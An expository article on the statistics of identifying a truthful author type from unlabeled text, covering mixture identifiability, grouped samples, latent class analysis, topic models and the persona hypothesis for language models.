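# Can a truthful author type be identified from unlabeled text?

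## What it would mean to find a truthful author type in text

A truthful author type is a class of authors whose claims are true more often than those of other authors in the same body of text. Web text rarely has labels showing which claims are true or which authors are reliable. Someone who wants to find this class without outside help must rely on patterns in the writing, such as which claims appear together and which authors contradict each other. Whether those patterns are enough is a statistical question about identifying hidden groups. It has become a practical question with large language models, which learn to predict the next word in enormous collections of mostly human text. The first stage of their training, called pretraining, provides no truth labels.

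In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) asked how a language model could distinguish true statements from false ones when nobody had told it which sources to trust. In their example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) claims that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, while InfoWars, a conspiracy site, claims that DNA contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. Both claims enter the training data as unlabeled text. On the classic view of language models, a model asked about vaccine safety should lean towards whichever answer is more frequent in its data, true or not. Yet earlier work had shown that researchers could partly recover whether a statement was true from a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

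The proposed answer starts from the fact that each author makes many claims. An author who is wrong about vaccines in the first paragraph will probably be wrong about them in the fourth. Authors who share the same habits form a type, and the type affects which sentences occur together.

### A model of how the text arises

Suppose there are $r$ types of author, and type $z$ accounts for a share $\pi_z$ of the texts, with the shares adding up to 1. Each text then comes from three draws:

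1. Draw a type $z$ with probability $\pi_z$.
2. Draw an author $\theta$ from that type, with probability $p(\theta \mid z)$.
3. Draw a text $x$ from that author, with probability $p(x \mid \theta)$.

A reader sees only $x$. Averaging over the two hidden draws gives the distribution of the text:

$$p(x) = \sum_{z=1}^{r} \pi_z \, p_z(x), \qquad p_z(x) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid z)\, d\theta .$$

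Statisticians call $p(x)$ a mixture, the distributions $p_z(x)$ its components and the shares $\pi_z$ its weights. In *Introduction to finite mixtures*, Green (2017) describes the same construction for any kind of data, where a hidden group is drawn first and then an observation is drawn from that group's distribution. The extra layer for authors follows Joshi and colleagues, who draw an author's parameters from a persona (their word for the type) and the text from the author. In the simplest version, all authors of a type write with the same probabilities, and drawing an author makes no difference to a single text. It matters when an author writes two texts, because both share a type.

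Mixtures have a long history outside language. In 1893 the biologist Walter Weldon noticed that the ratio of forehead to body length in female shore crabs had a lopsided histogram, and speculated that the population was splitting in two. Karl Pearson, as Green recounts, then fitted a mixture of two bell curves to Weldon's data, without labels showing which group each crab belonged to. He chose the mixture's five parameters (two means, two spreads and a weight) to match the moments of the measurements. An author type is roughly like one of Weldon's suspected subpopulations, with web pages in place of crabs.

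*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a textual version, an imaginary encyclopedia written by a committee with equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. A single author writes each unsigned article by listing things he or she believes. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but many articles are coherent because some of the authors have coherent beliefs.

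Such structure is useful to anything that predicts text. If $c$ is the text so far and $u$ is what comes next, then

$$p(u \mid c) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid c)\, p(u \mid c, z).$$

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the target of pretraining in this form, with an integral over hidden author states (emotions, beliefs, goals) that the data does not encode. A small example shows how inferring the type improves prediction. Suppose there are two equally common types. The first type writes sentence $s_1$ with probability 0.8 and sentence $s_2$ with probability 0.9, and the second type writes them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose also that the sentences are conditionally independent, meaning that once the type is known, one sentence gives no further information about the other. With no context, $s_2$ has probability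 0.5. After $s_1$, the first type has probability 0.8 by Bayes' rule, so the probability of $s_2$ rises to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, where they define a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents and note that inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict.

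The model is a simplification. Andreas points out that real training data also includes text written with no particular intention to communicate, and text from automated processes. Many documents have more than one author.

### What identifiability means

The mixture equation describes how hidden quantities produce text. Finding a truthful type means inferring those quantities from the text, which is possible only if different hidden quantities give different distributions of text. A parameter of a statistical model is identifiable when no two values of it produce the same distribution of observations, that is, when the map from parameters to distributions is injective. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term in 1949. In *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) describe the question as whether one could,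 in principle, recover the parameters if one knew the distribution exactly.

Author types sometimes cannot be identified from unlabeled text, even in very simple cases. *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (Gordon, Jahn and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single yes-or-no observation. Applied to authors, the example compares two possible worlds. In the first, half of all authors affirm some claim with probability 3/4 and the other half with probability 1/4. In the second, half always affirm it and half never do. If each author makes only one statement, the probability that a statement affirms the claim is 1/2 in both worlds, so even a reader with infinitely many statements could not tell which world they came from.

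Such ambiguity arises when one component is a blend of others, because a statistician can replace it with that blend and adjust the weights without changing the distribution of text. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) restates Yakowitz and Spragins's 1968 result that the finite mixtures from a family of distributions are identifiable, apart from the order of the components, if and only if the distributions in the family are linearly independent. This means that no finite weighted combination of them cancels out. A theory that allows an author type to have any distribution over text fails this test, so any positive answer must restrict how authors write.

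Strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions, is often too strong a requirement. If two types happen to write with exactly the same probabilities, any division of their joint weight between them gives the same text. Such coincidences typically fill a set of measure zero, which parameters chosen at random would hit with probability zero. A model is generically identifiable when its parameters are identifiable everywhere outside such a set, and Allman and colleagues argue that this is generally sufficient for data analysis. Statisticians had for decades used mixtures of several yes-or-no variables, for instance to classify bacteria, while knowing that these mixtures were not strictly identifiable. Generic identifiability may be less reassuring for authors, because they do not choose their habits at random. For example, two sites can match because one deliberately copies the other's articles.

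Identifiability differs from estimation. A finite sample gives only an approximate picture of $p(x)$, but the error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) contrasts this error with an identification problem, which persists however large the sample becomes. A mixture can also be identifiable but practically impossible to estimate. For mixtures of independent variables, Gordon and colleagues show that the amount of data needed to estimate the parameters grows exponentially with the number of types. A corpus might therefore be large enough to recover two types of author easily but too small to recover fifty.

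### Separation, naming and what a trained model does

Whatever we assume about how authors write, the numbering of the types remains ambiguous. If we swap the numbers of two types and each keeps its weight and component, the sum for $p(x)$ has the same terms in a different order. With $r$ types there are $r!$ possible numberings, or 120 for five types. The map from parameters to distributions is therefore always at least $r!$-to-one, and Allman and colleagues count a mixture as identifiable if renumbering is the only freedom left. Green goes further and denies that relabeling is a failure of identifiability at all, since the numbers are artifacts of the notation.

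Most uses of mixtures don't require knowing which component is which. Pearson, for example, did not need to know which bell curve came first. But someone looking for a truthful type who has sorted authors perfectly into two piles still wants to know which pile to believe. The inquiry therefore has two tasks. *Separation* recovers the types up to relabeling: their weights, their components and, where an author has written enough, which authors belong together. *Naming* then determines which of the separated types is the reliable one. In Andreas's encyclopedia example, separation would mean discovering that there are A-type, B-type and O-type authors. The example works even though Andreas never specifies whether the A-propositions or the B-propositions are true.

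Green mentions a milder form of the same difficulty. Even when a group has a meaning, such as "the group with the largest variance", an analyst cannot expect the numbering of groups in a fitted mixture to reflect it. The analyst can still find that group by computing the variance of every fitted group and picking the largest. But computing how often a group's claims are true requires a list of the true claims, which the mixture equation does not contain.

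A broader definition of identifiability makes naming precise. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) starts with a "statistical universe" of everything that might be the case. One map takes each possibility to what an observer would see, and another takes it to the quantity of interest. The quantity is identifiable at a given observation if it has the same value in every possibility that fits the observation. For naming, a possibility is a mixture together with an assignment of true or false to each claim, the observation is the distribution of the text, and the quantity of interest is which component has the higher rate of true claims. Naming succeeds if the same component has the higher rate in every possibility that fits the text distribution, so success depends on which possibilities the statistical universe includes.

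Both tasks concern what the exact distribution of the text determines. Even if that distribution is enough to make a task possible, a trained predictor may not carry it out. Pretraining brings a model's predictions close to the distribution of its corpus, and Kang and colleagues note that the two coincide in the ideal limit of unlimited representative data and complete training. But a model can match the distribution without recovering the components of the mixture. Gordon and colleagues distinguish *learning* a mixture, or producing some model with similar statistics, from *identifying* it, or getting close to the true parameters. In the two-sentence example above, a program that only counted how often $s_2$ accompanies $s_1$ would also arrive at 0.74, though nothing inside it would correspond to a type. A perfect fit also doesn't determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar input. The position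 paper *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger and colleagues, 2024) describes models that all achieve perfect test loss but still behave differently, because the loss does not constrain them on prompts that have zero probability in the training distribution.

### True claims, reliable authors and honest authors

Truth is a property of individual claims, while reliability is the rate at which an author or type makes true ones. An author who is right nine times in ten still makes some false claims, and a conspiracy site can print the correct date. Finding the reliable type would therefore give good evidence about a disputed claim but would not settle whether it is true.

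Truthfulness is also different from honesty. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a speaker truthful if what it says is true and honest if it believes what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between accuracy, which compares belief with fact, and honesty, which compares statement with belief. Both papers are about AI systems, but the distinction also applies to human authors. Someone who sincerely repeats a false rumor is honest but wrong, while a well-informed fraudster publishes falsehoods despite having accurate beliefs.

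It is hard to tell from text which of these two one is reading. In the fuller model that Andreas sets out, a population supplies agents with beliefs and desires, which together produce an intention to communicate, and the intention produces an utterance. The corpus contains only the utterances. A person who thinks vaccines cause cancer and wants to warn the neighbors can write the same article as a person who thinks they are safe and wants to sell a rival remedy. No statistical method could separate two such authors into different types. A "truthful" author type therefore has to be defined by the accuracy of what its authors write, not their sincerity.

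Finding a truthful author type also requires a standard of truth. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most domain experts agree on. They define untruthful text as plausible but incorrect information that could mislead a user, which excludes blatant errors and statements that a model makes up without support in its training data. By this definition, a lone dissenter who later turns out to be right counts as untruthful in the meantime. This is a tolerable problem for vaccine safety but a larger one at the frontier of a science.

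### The persona hypothesis

The idea that a language model tracks the author behind a text goes back, in this line of work, to Andreas, who argued that in the course of predicting the next word, models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context. These representations then influence what the model generates. The argument concerned agents in general. Joshi and colleagues applied it to truth, and in doing so turned a general question about mixtures into a specific claim about language models. Their persona hypothesis has two parts:

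1. Language models infer from the context the persona of a group of truthful or untruthful authors, represent that persona in their activations, and generate text consistent with it.
2. They can do so only if the authors of truthful text in the pretraining data do share a persona, meaning that their writing has features in common.

The first part is about what a trained predictor does. The second is a condition the corpus must meet for truthful authors to be separable from others. The condition is needed because, the paper assumes, no single author is right about everything. The CDC may be reliable on vaccines but have nothing to offer on tax law. A model could learn what the CDC would say and what a good tax lawyer would say without connecting the two. To form anything like a general notion of truth, it would have to group authors who are accurate in different fields, so their writing must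 have some detectable similarity. The paper suggests formality and consistency with certain facts as candidates. Joshi and colleagues tested both parts, using an existing language model for the first and small models trained on artificial arithmetic for the second.

The wider idea of personas has since become a common way to think about language models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users meet. They credit Andreas, among others. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds specifically on the truthfulness version.

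Neither part of the hypothesis requires the shared features to be related to truth. In the 2024 version, Joshi and colleagues leave open what the features are and whether they are spurious. A model that had only learned to group formal writers together would put the CDC and the BBC in one cluster and InfoWars in another, but it would also group a fraudulent but well-edited source with the CDC.

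## How repeated statements by the same author reveal types

When each author makes only one statement, different mixtures of types can produce the same text. Several statements per author often remove the ambiguity, because a reader who knows which statements share an author can count how often they agree, and that depends on what the types are like. Statisticians call such data grouped samples. Each group contains statements from one author, and so from one type.

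Suppose there are two types of author. The first type makes up 60% of authors and cites a source in each sentence with probability 0.9. The second type does so with probability 0.3. Given the author's type, the sentences are independent. A reader records only whether each sentence cites a source. The reader knows which sentences share an author but doesn't know the numbers 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6.

### One, two and three sentences per author

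With one sentence per author, the reader learns only the overall probability of a citation, which is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. Many other mixtures give the same probability, as in the earlier example.

With two sentences per author, the reader also learns how often both cite a source, which is $0.6 \times 0.9^2 + 0.4 \times 0.3^2 = 0.522$. If all authors had the same citation rate, this would be $0.66^2 = 0.4356$. The difference of 0.0864 is the variance of the citation rate across authors, so the reader now knows that authors differ. The reader still can't tell how they differ, because two equally common types with rates of about 0.954 and 0.366 would also give 0.66 and 0.522. For any weight between 0.43 and 0.83 on the high-citing type, some pair of rates matches both figures.

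A third sentence by the same author makes it possible to distinguish this mixture from the equal-weight alternative. All three sentences cite a source with probability $0.6 \times 0.9^3 + 0.4 \times 0.3^3 = 0.4482$, compared with 0.4586 under the alternative. The probabilities that one, two and three sentences all cite a source are the first three moments of the citation rate, written $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$ below.

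To work backwards from the moments, treat the two unknown rates as the roots of a quadratic, $x^2 - sx + p = 0$, where $s$ is their sum and $p$ their product. Each rate then satisfies $x^2 = sx - p$, and multiplying by $x$ gives $x^3 = sx^2 - px$. Averaging both equations over the two types, with their weights, turns powers of $x$ into moments:

$$\mu_2 = s\mu_1 - p, \qquad \mu_3 = s\mu_2 - p\mu_1 .$$

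Filling in the numbers gives $0.522 = 0.66s - p$ and $0.4482 = 0.522s - 0.66p$. The solution is $s = 1.2$ and $p = 0.27$, and the roots of $x^2 - 1.2x + 0.27$ are 0.9 and 0.3. The weight $w$ of the first type satisfies $0.9w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.66$, so $w = 0.6$. Prony published essentially this method in 1795. *The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem, with Application to Topic Models* (Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues, 2020) analyzes it for any number $k$ of types and calls the task the $k$-coin problem, because each author's sentences behave like repeated flips of one of $k$ biased coins.

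This calculation separates authors into two types but doesn't identify which type is truthful. The authors who cite sources in 90% of their sentences could be careful scholars or fraudsters who invent references. Recording something closer to the truth, such as whether each sentence says that vaccines are safe, would not help. The same algebra would give two rates and a weight, without showing which type was right.

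It also assumes that there are exactly two types. Three types with citation rates of 1, 0.66 and 0.2, and weights of about 0.32, 0.45 and 0.23, match all three moments. They first differ from the true mixture in the fourth:

| Rates (weights) | One sentence cites | Two of two cite | Three of three cite | Four of four cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.3 (0.6, 0.4) | 0.66 | 0.522 | 0.4482 | 0.3969 |
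| 0.954, 0.366 (0.5, 0.5) | 0.66 | 0.522 | 0.4586 | 0.4230 |
| 1, 0.66, 0.2 (0.32, 0.45, 0.23) | 0.66 | 0.522 | 0.4482 | 0.4029 |

A reader therefore needs three sentences per author if they assume there are two types, and four if they want to check that there are only two. For $k$ types, Gordon and colleagues give these numbers as $2k-1$ and $2k$.

### How many observations are enough

The same numbers hold for features that aren't yes-or-no. In *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved that $2m-1$ observations per group are enough to identify any mixture of $m$ components, where $m$ is the number written $r$ earlier. They made no assumptions about the components, so an observation could be a word, a whole sentence or a measurement of style. They also proved that for any $m$, some mixtures can't be identified from $2m-2$ observations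 per group. Others had already found the bound in narrower settings, starting with Teicher's 1963 result for repeated yes-or-no trials.

For a yes-or-no feature, a mixture of $m$ types has $m$ rates and $m-1$ free weights, which makes $2m-1$ unknowns. A group of $n sentences by the same author gives only $n$ moments, so at least $2m-1$ sentences per author are needed. With two types and two sentences per author, there are three unknowns but only two equations, which is why a range of weights remained possible.

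*An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2016) distinguishes two properties that earlier work had given the same name. A mixture is *identifiable* from groups of $n$ observations if no other mixture with the same number of components or fewer gives the same distribution of groups. It is *determined* if no other mixture with any number of components does. In the citation example, three sentences per author make the two-type mixture identifiable but not determined, because the three-type rival gives the same distribution of groups. In general, $2m$ observations per group make any mixture of $m$ components determined, and $2m-1$ are not always enough. The difference matters for author types because nobody knows in advance how many there are.

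Fewer observations are enough when the types' distributions are linearly independent. Three observations per author then identify the mixture, and four determine it. With a yes-or-no feature, at most two types can be linearly independent. For instance, a type with a citation rate of 0.6 is the average of types with rates of 0.9 and 0.3. If the reader records which of thousands of words an author uses, dozens of types could easily be linearly independent.

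Two observations per group are enough if the types' distributions are *jointly irreducible*, meaning that any weighted combination of them that forms a valid probability distribution has no negative weights. The citation example fails this condition because 1.1 times the first type's distribution minus 0.1 times the second's is a valid distribution, with a citation rate of 0.96. The condition holds if each type sometimes writes something that no other type ever writes, as with the anchor words of topic models, but types whose vocabularies overlap completely can also meet it.

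There are intermediate assumptions between none and full linear independence. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) shows that if every set of $k$ of the $m$ types is linearly independent, then $(2m-1)/(k-1)$ observations per author, rounded up, are enough, and that this bound can't be improved. Suppose there are ten types and the reader sorts sentences into five kinds, such as anecdotes, statistics and references to studies. Any five distributions over five categories are linearly independent except by coincidence, so $k = 5$ and the bound is $19/4$, which rounds up to five sentences per author. With a yes-or-no feature, $k = 2$, so the same ten types need nineteen sentences per author.

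| Assumption about the $m$ components | Observations that identify them | Observations that determine them |
|---|---|---|
| They are distinct | $2m-1$ | $2m$ |
| Every $k$ of them are linearly independent | $(2m-1)/(k-1)$, rounded up | an even $n$ with $(k-1)(n-1) \geq 2m-2$ |
| They are all linearly independent | 3 | 4 |
| They are jointly irreducible | 2 | 2 |

These theorems assume that the reader knows the exact distribution of groups. Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott (2020), in *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations*, connected them to finite samples by proving that if a mixture is identifiable and an estimate with the right number of components approaches the true distribution of groups, then the estimate's components approach the true components, up to renumbering. They applied their method to pairs of words from tweets, and suggested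 that the $2m-1$ bound is probably pessimistic in practice. Vandermeulen and Scott warn that some techniques may significantly limit what anyone can learn about the mixture by breaking longer documents into pairs or triples of words.

### Latent class analysis

So far, every observation has measured the same habit. An author also has many different habits: whether they cite sources, whether they write formally, whether they affirm some claim about vaccines. Latent class analysis is the statistical method for this case. It assumes that each person belongs to one of $m$ hidden classes and that the variables are independent given the class. If $p_{ij}(x_j)$ is the probability that a member of class $i$ has value $x_j$ on variable $j$, and $\pi_i$ is the share of class $i$, then

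$$P(x_1, \dots, x_p) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \pi_i \prod_{j=1}^{p} p_{ij}(x_j).$$

Medical researchers use latent class models when they have several imperfect tests for a disease and no definitive one. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, they treat the patient's true condition as the hidden class and use the pattern of test results to estimate how common the disease is and how accurate each test is. An unlabeled corpus is similar, with authors in place of patients.

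Two variables are not enough. The joint distribution of two variables is a table of numbers, and the latent class model writes that table as a product of matrices. One can usually slip an invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors and obtain a different set of classes that fits the same table. A third variable blocks this move under a condition that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. For each of the three variables, write a matrix with one row per class, where the row lists that class's probabilities for the variable's possible values. The *Kruskal rank* of the matrix is the largest number $I$ such that every set of $I$ rows is linearly independent. If all classes have positive weight and the three ranks satisfy

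$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \geq 2m + 2,$$

then the distribution fixes all the parameters, up to renumbering the classes.

For two types and three yes-or-no features, the condition requires the ranks to add up to 6. Each feature contributes 2 if the types differ on it. If the types are equally likely to write formally, that feature contributes only 1 and the condition fails. It should fail in this case, because only two features still help distinguish the types. With three types, the ranks would have to add up to 8, but the maximum for three yes-or-no features is 6.

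Allman and colleagues extended Kruskal's result to more variables by clumping them. They divide the variables into three groups and treat each group as a single variable whose value is the whole combination. Three yes-or-no features, for example, become one variable with eight possible values. Because the original variables are independent given the class, the clumped ones are too, and Kruskal's theorem applies to them. A clump of $q$ yes-or-no features has $2^q$ values, so its Kruskal rank is normally $m$ once $2^q \geq m$. Two such clumps and one leftover feature give $m + m + 2$, exactly the required total. The parameters are therefore generically identifiable if the number of yes-or-no features is at least

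$$p \geq 2\lceil \log_2 m \rceil + 1 .$$

Clumping also leads to the $2m-1$ bound for repeated observations of one habit. The $2m-1$ observations can be split into two clumps of $m-1$, with one left over. Vandermeulen and Scott show that for $m$ distinct components, $m-1$ repetitions are enough to make the clumped distributions linearly independent. Each clump then has rank $m$, and the remaining observation has rank at least 2.

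For fifty types, the bound is 13 for different features but 99 for repeated observations of a single yes-or-no habit. The first bound is lower because it holds only generically, meaning that it can fail for a set of parameters of measure zero. The observed probabilities in a latent class model are polynomials in the parameters, and the parameters where Kruskal's condition fails are solutions of certain polynomial equations. Unless such an equation holds everywhere, its solutions have measure zero, like a curve in a plane. This exceptional set includes the case where each type has the same rate on all thirteen features, because the features are then equivalent to thirteen observations of one habit, which are far too few. According to Gordon and colleagues (2023), guaranteeing identification of every mixture whose types all differ on every feature again requires $2m-1$ features.

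Identifiability can also fail generically, even when a parameter count suggests that it should hold. The statistician Leo Goodman described a case with three classes and four yes-or-no variables. The model has twelve probabilities and two free weights, or 14 parameters, while the joint distribution of the four variables has $2^4 - 1 = 15$ dimensions. Yet the distributions that the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so for almost every choice of the parameters, a continuous range of other choices gives exactly the same distribution. Clumping the four variables into three groups gives ranks of 3, 2 and 2, which total 7, one short of the required 8. Adding a fifth variable raises the total to 8.

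These models assume that an author's type stays fixed. In a hidden Markov model, the type can change from one sentence to the next, with probabilities that depend only on the current type, as when an article moves from a reporter's voice to a long quotation. Allman and colleagues handle this case with the same three-way split. Given the type behind the middle sentence, that sentence, the block before it and the block after it are independent of one another. For $m$ types and a yes-or-no feature, $2m-1$ consecutive sentences are enough for generic identifiability, and fewer are enough if the feature has more values. The exceptions include texts in which each sentence's type is drawn independently, because neighboring sentences then carry no information about each other.

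### An unknown number of types

Kruskal's theorem assumes the number of classes is known, and some limit on that number is necessary. *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (2023) points out that with $n$ yes-or-no variables, a mixture of $2^n$ classes can reproduce any distribution by giving each possible sequence its own class. The determinedness results partly solve this problem, because with $2m$ observations per author a reader can verify that $m$ types are enough.

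That check relies on the model being exactly right, and real authors of one type won't all have the same citation rate. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) studied what happens when the assumed shape of the components is slightly wrong. Their Bayesian analysis assigns a probability to each possible number of components and updates it as data arrive. If the shape is correct, the probability concentrates on the true number. If it is even slightly wrong, the probability of every finite number eventually falls to zero, because adding components keeps improving the fit. When the analyst sets an upper limit, the estimate typically ends up at that limit. In two sets of gene expression data, the analysis seemed to settle on a definite number at each sample size, but that number rose as the sample grew.

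Cai and colleagues verified their conditions for bell curves and similar families, which suit a continuous measurement such as average sentence length better than a yes-or-no feature. With $n$ yes-or-no features, the number of types can't grow without limit, because $2^n$ classes can fit any distribution, but the practical danger is much the same. If careful authors cite sources at rates spread between 0.85 and 0.95, a reader with enough long texts will find that two types don't quite fit and may split the careful authors into several. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) calls this sort of misspecification frequent in practice, "perhaps even invariable". An estimated number of author types is therefore better read as a measure of how finely the data let a reader describe authors than as a count of the types in the population.

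### Types with similar habits

Types that behave similarly are identifiable in principle but can require very large samples. Suppose the two types in the running example cited sources with probabilities of 0.684 and 0.624, with the same weights as before. The overall rate is still 0.66, but the gap between the types is ten times smaller. An equal-weight mixture can again match the first two moments, but the third moments now differ by about 0.00001 instead of 0.01. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference a thousand times smaller takes about a million times as many authors.

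Gordon and colleagues give a general bound for repeated observations. If $\zeta$ is the smallest gap between any two types' rates and $w_{\min}$ is the weight of the rarest type, their algorithm needs about

$$\left(\frac{1}{w_{\min}}\right)^2 \left(\frac{1}{\zeta}\right)^{O(k)}$$

authors who each supply $2k$ sentences. The exponent grows in proportion to the number of types, and this is not a weakness of the algorithm. Even if each author supplies some fixed multiple of $k$ sentences, any method needs a number of authors that grows exponentially with $k$. The outlook is similar for different features. Gordon and colleagues achieved a sample size of $(1/\zeta)^{O(k)}$ there as well, apart from factors for the rarest type and the desired accuracy, and proved a lower bound that nearly matches it.

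The $k$-coin problem becomes trivial once there are on the order of $k^2 \log k$ observations per author, because the reader can then estimate each author's rate directly and look for clusters. In the original example, an author of the first type who writes 100 sentences will cite a source in about 90 of them, give or take 3, and an author of the second type in about 30, give or take 5, so hardly anyone would be misclassified. A corpus with many prolific authors is therefore much more informative than its total size suggests, provided the reader can tell who wrote what.

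Another option is not to require that every type be recovered. *Efficient Algorithms for Sparse Moment Problems without Separation* (Fan and Li, 2022) measures the error of an estimated mixture by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the true one. Merging two types with nearly equal rates adds very little error on this measure, and so does missing a very rare type. The accuracy that the method requires of the moments then doesn't depend on the gap between types. This trade-off is reasonable for many purposes, but less so for finding truthful authors, because scholars and skilled imitators of scholars could have nearly identical citation habits and very different rates of true claims. Merging them would barely affect the description of the text, but it would lose the distinction between the more and less truthful authors.

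### Topics and genres that look like types

All these results depend on conditional independence, meaning that once an author's type is fixed, one of their sentences gives no further information about another. In the citation example, the first sign of distinct types was that two sentences by the same author both cited a source more often than they would by chance. Anything else that makes an author's sentences resemble each other produces the same sign. For example, an author may cite a source in one sentence because the previous sentence did, or because the whole document is a literature review.

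Genre is probably the most serious case. The moments 0.66, 0.522 and 0.4482 would also arise if every author were equally reliable, with 60% writing news reports that cite at a rate of 0.9 and 40% keeping diaries that cite at a rate of 0.3. If genre and care both matter, the stronger influence can hide the weaker one. For example, there might be four groups of equal size: careful reporters who cite with probability 0.9, careless reporters with 0.8, careful diarists with 0.2 and careless diarists with 0.1. A reader who assumes two types and applies the three-sentence calculation will recover two equally common types with rates of about 0.85 and 0.15. These types match the two genres and don't separate careful authors from careless ones. Recovering all four groups takes seven sentences per author and a much larger sample, since the citation rates of careful and careless authors in each genre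 differ by only 0.1.

This problem is well known in latent class analysis. In diagnostic medicine, two tests that measure the same biomarker may err on the same patients, and ignoring this dependence biases the estimates of accuracy and prevalence. *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2020) adds that unmodeled dependence can create spurious classes, usually by inflating the number of classes that seems to fit best. *Beyond the number of classes* (Oberski, 2015) describes how practitioners often respond to a poor fit by adding classes, and notes that some of the dependence this captures may have no scientific interest. For authors, the extra classes could be topics, house styles or website templates.

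Lee and colleagues warn that the obvious repair, estimating correlations between features within each class, often makes the model unidentifiable or its estimates very unstable, because the hidden classes and the extra correlations can explain the same patterns. They tested a compromise that allows correlations but uses prior assumptions to keep them small. In simulations with two classes, ten yes-or-no variables and up to 1,000 people, the method often missed real dependence. Its chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 never reached the conventional 80%, and reaching 80% for a correlation of 0.5 required at least 500 people and loose prior assumptions.

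If the reader knows each document's genre, they can also look for types within one genre at a time. This keeps them from mistaking the difference between reporters and diarists for a difference in reliability. But each genre then has its own set of unnamed, arbitrarily numbered types, and the separate analyses don't link the careful reporters to the careful diarists. Authors who write in both genres could link the two sets, if there are enough of them and their habits carry over.

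## Documents that mix several voices

So far, each document has had one type of author, but much web text mixes several. A news report may quote a liar, a forum thread may have dozens of authors, and an article debunking a myth repeats it. Such documents can be described as mixtures of *voices*, where a voice is a way of writing with its own probabilities for words and claims. If a forum shows who wrote each post, a reader can split the thread into single-author texts. Otherwise, the reader must infer both what each voice is like and how much of each document belongs to it.

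Statisticians usually approach this problem with topic models, which treat a document as a blend of subjects. *Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) gives the example of an article that is half politics, a third sports and a sixth entertainment. The mathematics is the same if the components are voices instead of subjects.

### Documents as weighted averages

Let $a_{vk}$ be the probability that voice $k$ produces word $v$, and let $w_{kd}$ be the share of document $d$ that belongs to voice $k$. With $K$ voices, the probability of word $v$ in document $d$ is

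$$p_{vd} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{vk}\, w_{kd}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad P = AW .$$

Each column of $A$ is one voice's word distribution, and each column of $W$ lists one document's weights. The model ignores word order. If every document has a single type of author, each column of $W$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

The reader can estimate a document's column of $P$ as accurately as they like if the document is long enough. But the reader wants $A$ and $W$, and only their product is identified, as Freyaldenhoven, Ke and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models*.

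Suppose documents use only the words "evidence", "vaccine" and "hoax". A careful voice uses them with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and an alarmist voice with probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Every document mixes the two, with a weight $w$ between 0.1 and 0.9 on the careful voice. A different pair of voices, (0.55, 0.3, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.3, 0.55), gives every document the same word probabilities if its weight on the new careful voice is $1.25w - 0.125$, which always lies between 0 and 1. A document with $w = 0.9$ is 90% careful under the first pair of voices and 100% careful under the second.

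Longer documents don't resolve this ambiguity, because the two accounts assign the same probability to every sequence of words. More documents don't help either if their weights stay in the same range.

All the documents lie on a line segment, along which the probability of "evidence" runs from 0.15 to 0.55. Any two voices on the same line that enclose this segment can produce the documents. The line stops at (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7), because beyond those points some probability would be negative. The careful voice could therefore use "evidence" with any probability from 0.55 to 0.7, and the alarmist voice with any probability from 0 to 0.15. Three voices form a triangle instead of a segment. *Learning Topic Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) describes the general task for $K$ voices as finding a shape with $K$ corners that encloses all the documents, and many shapes usually do.

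### Anchor words

An anchor word is a word that only one voice produces. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) suggests "gunshot" for crime and "Nasdaq" for finance in a set of Associated Press articles. The idea comes from work on images. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden (2003) noted that data without zeros can have many factorizations. They proved that the factorization is unique, apart from order and scale, if each part of an image has a pixel found in no other part and the dataset includes every combination of parts. They tested this on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Existing software recovered all 16 limb positions, but several of them contained traces of the torso, which was in every drawing. Similarly, a standard notice on every page of a website might appear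 in several of the recovered voices.

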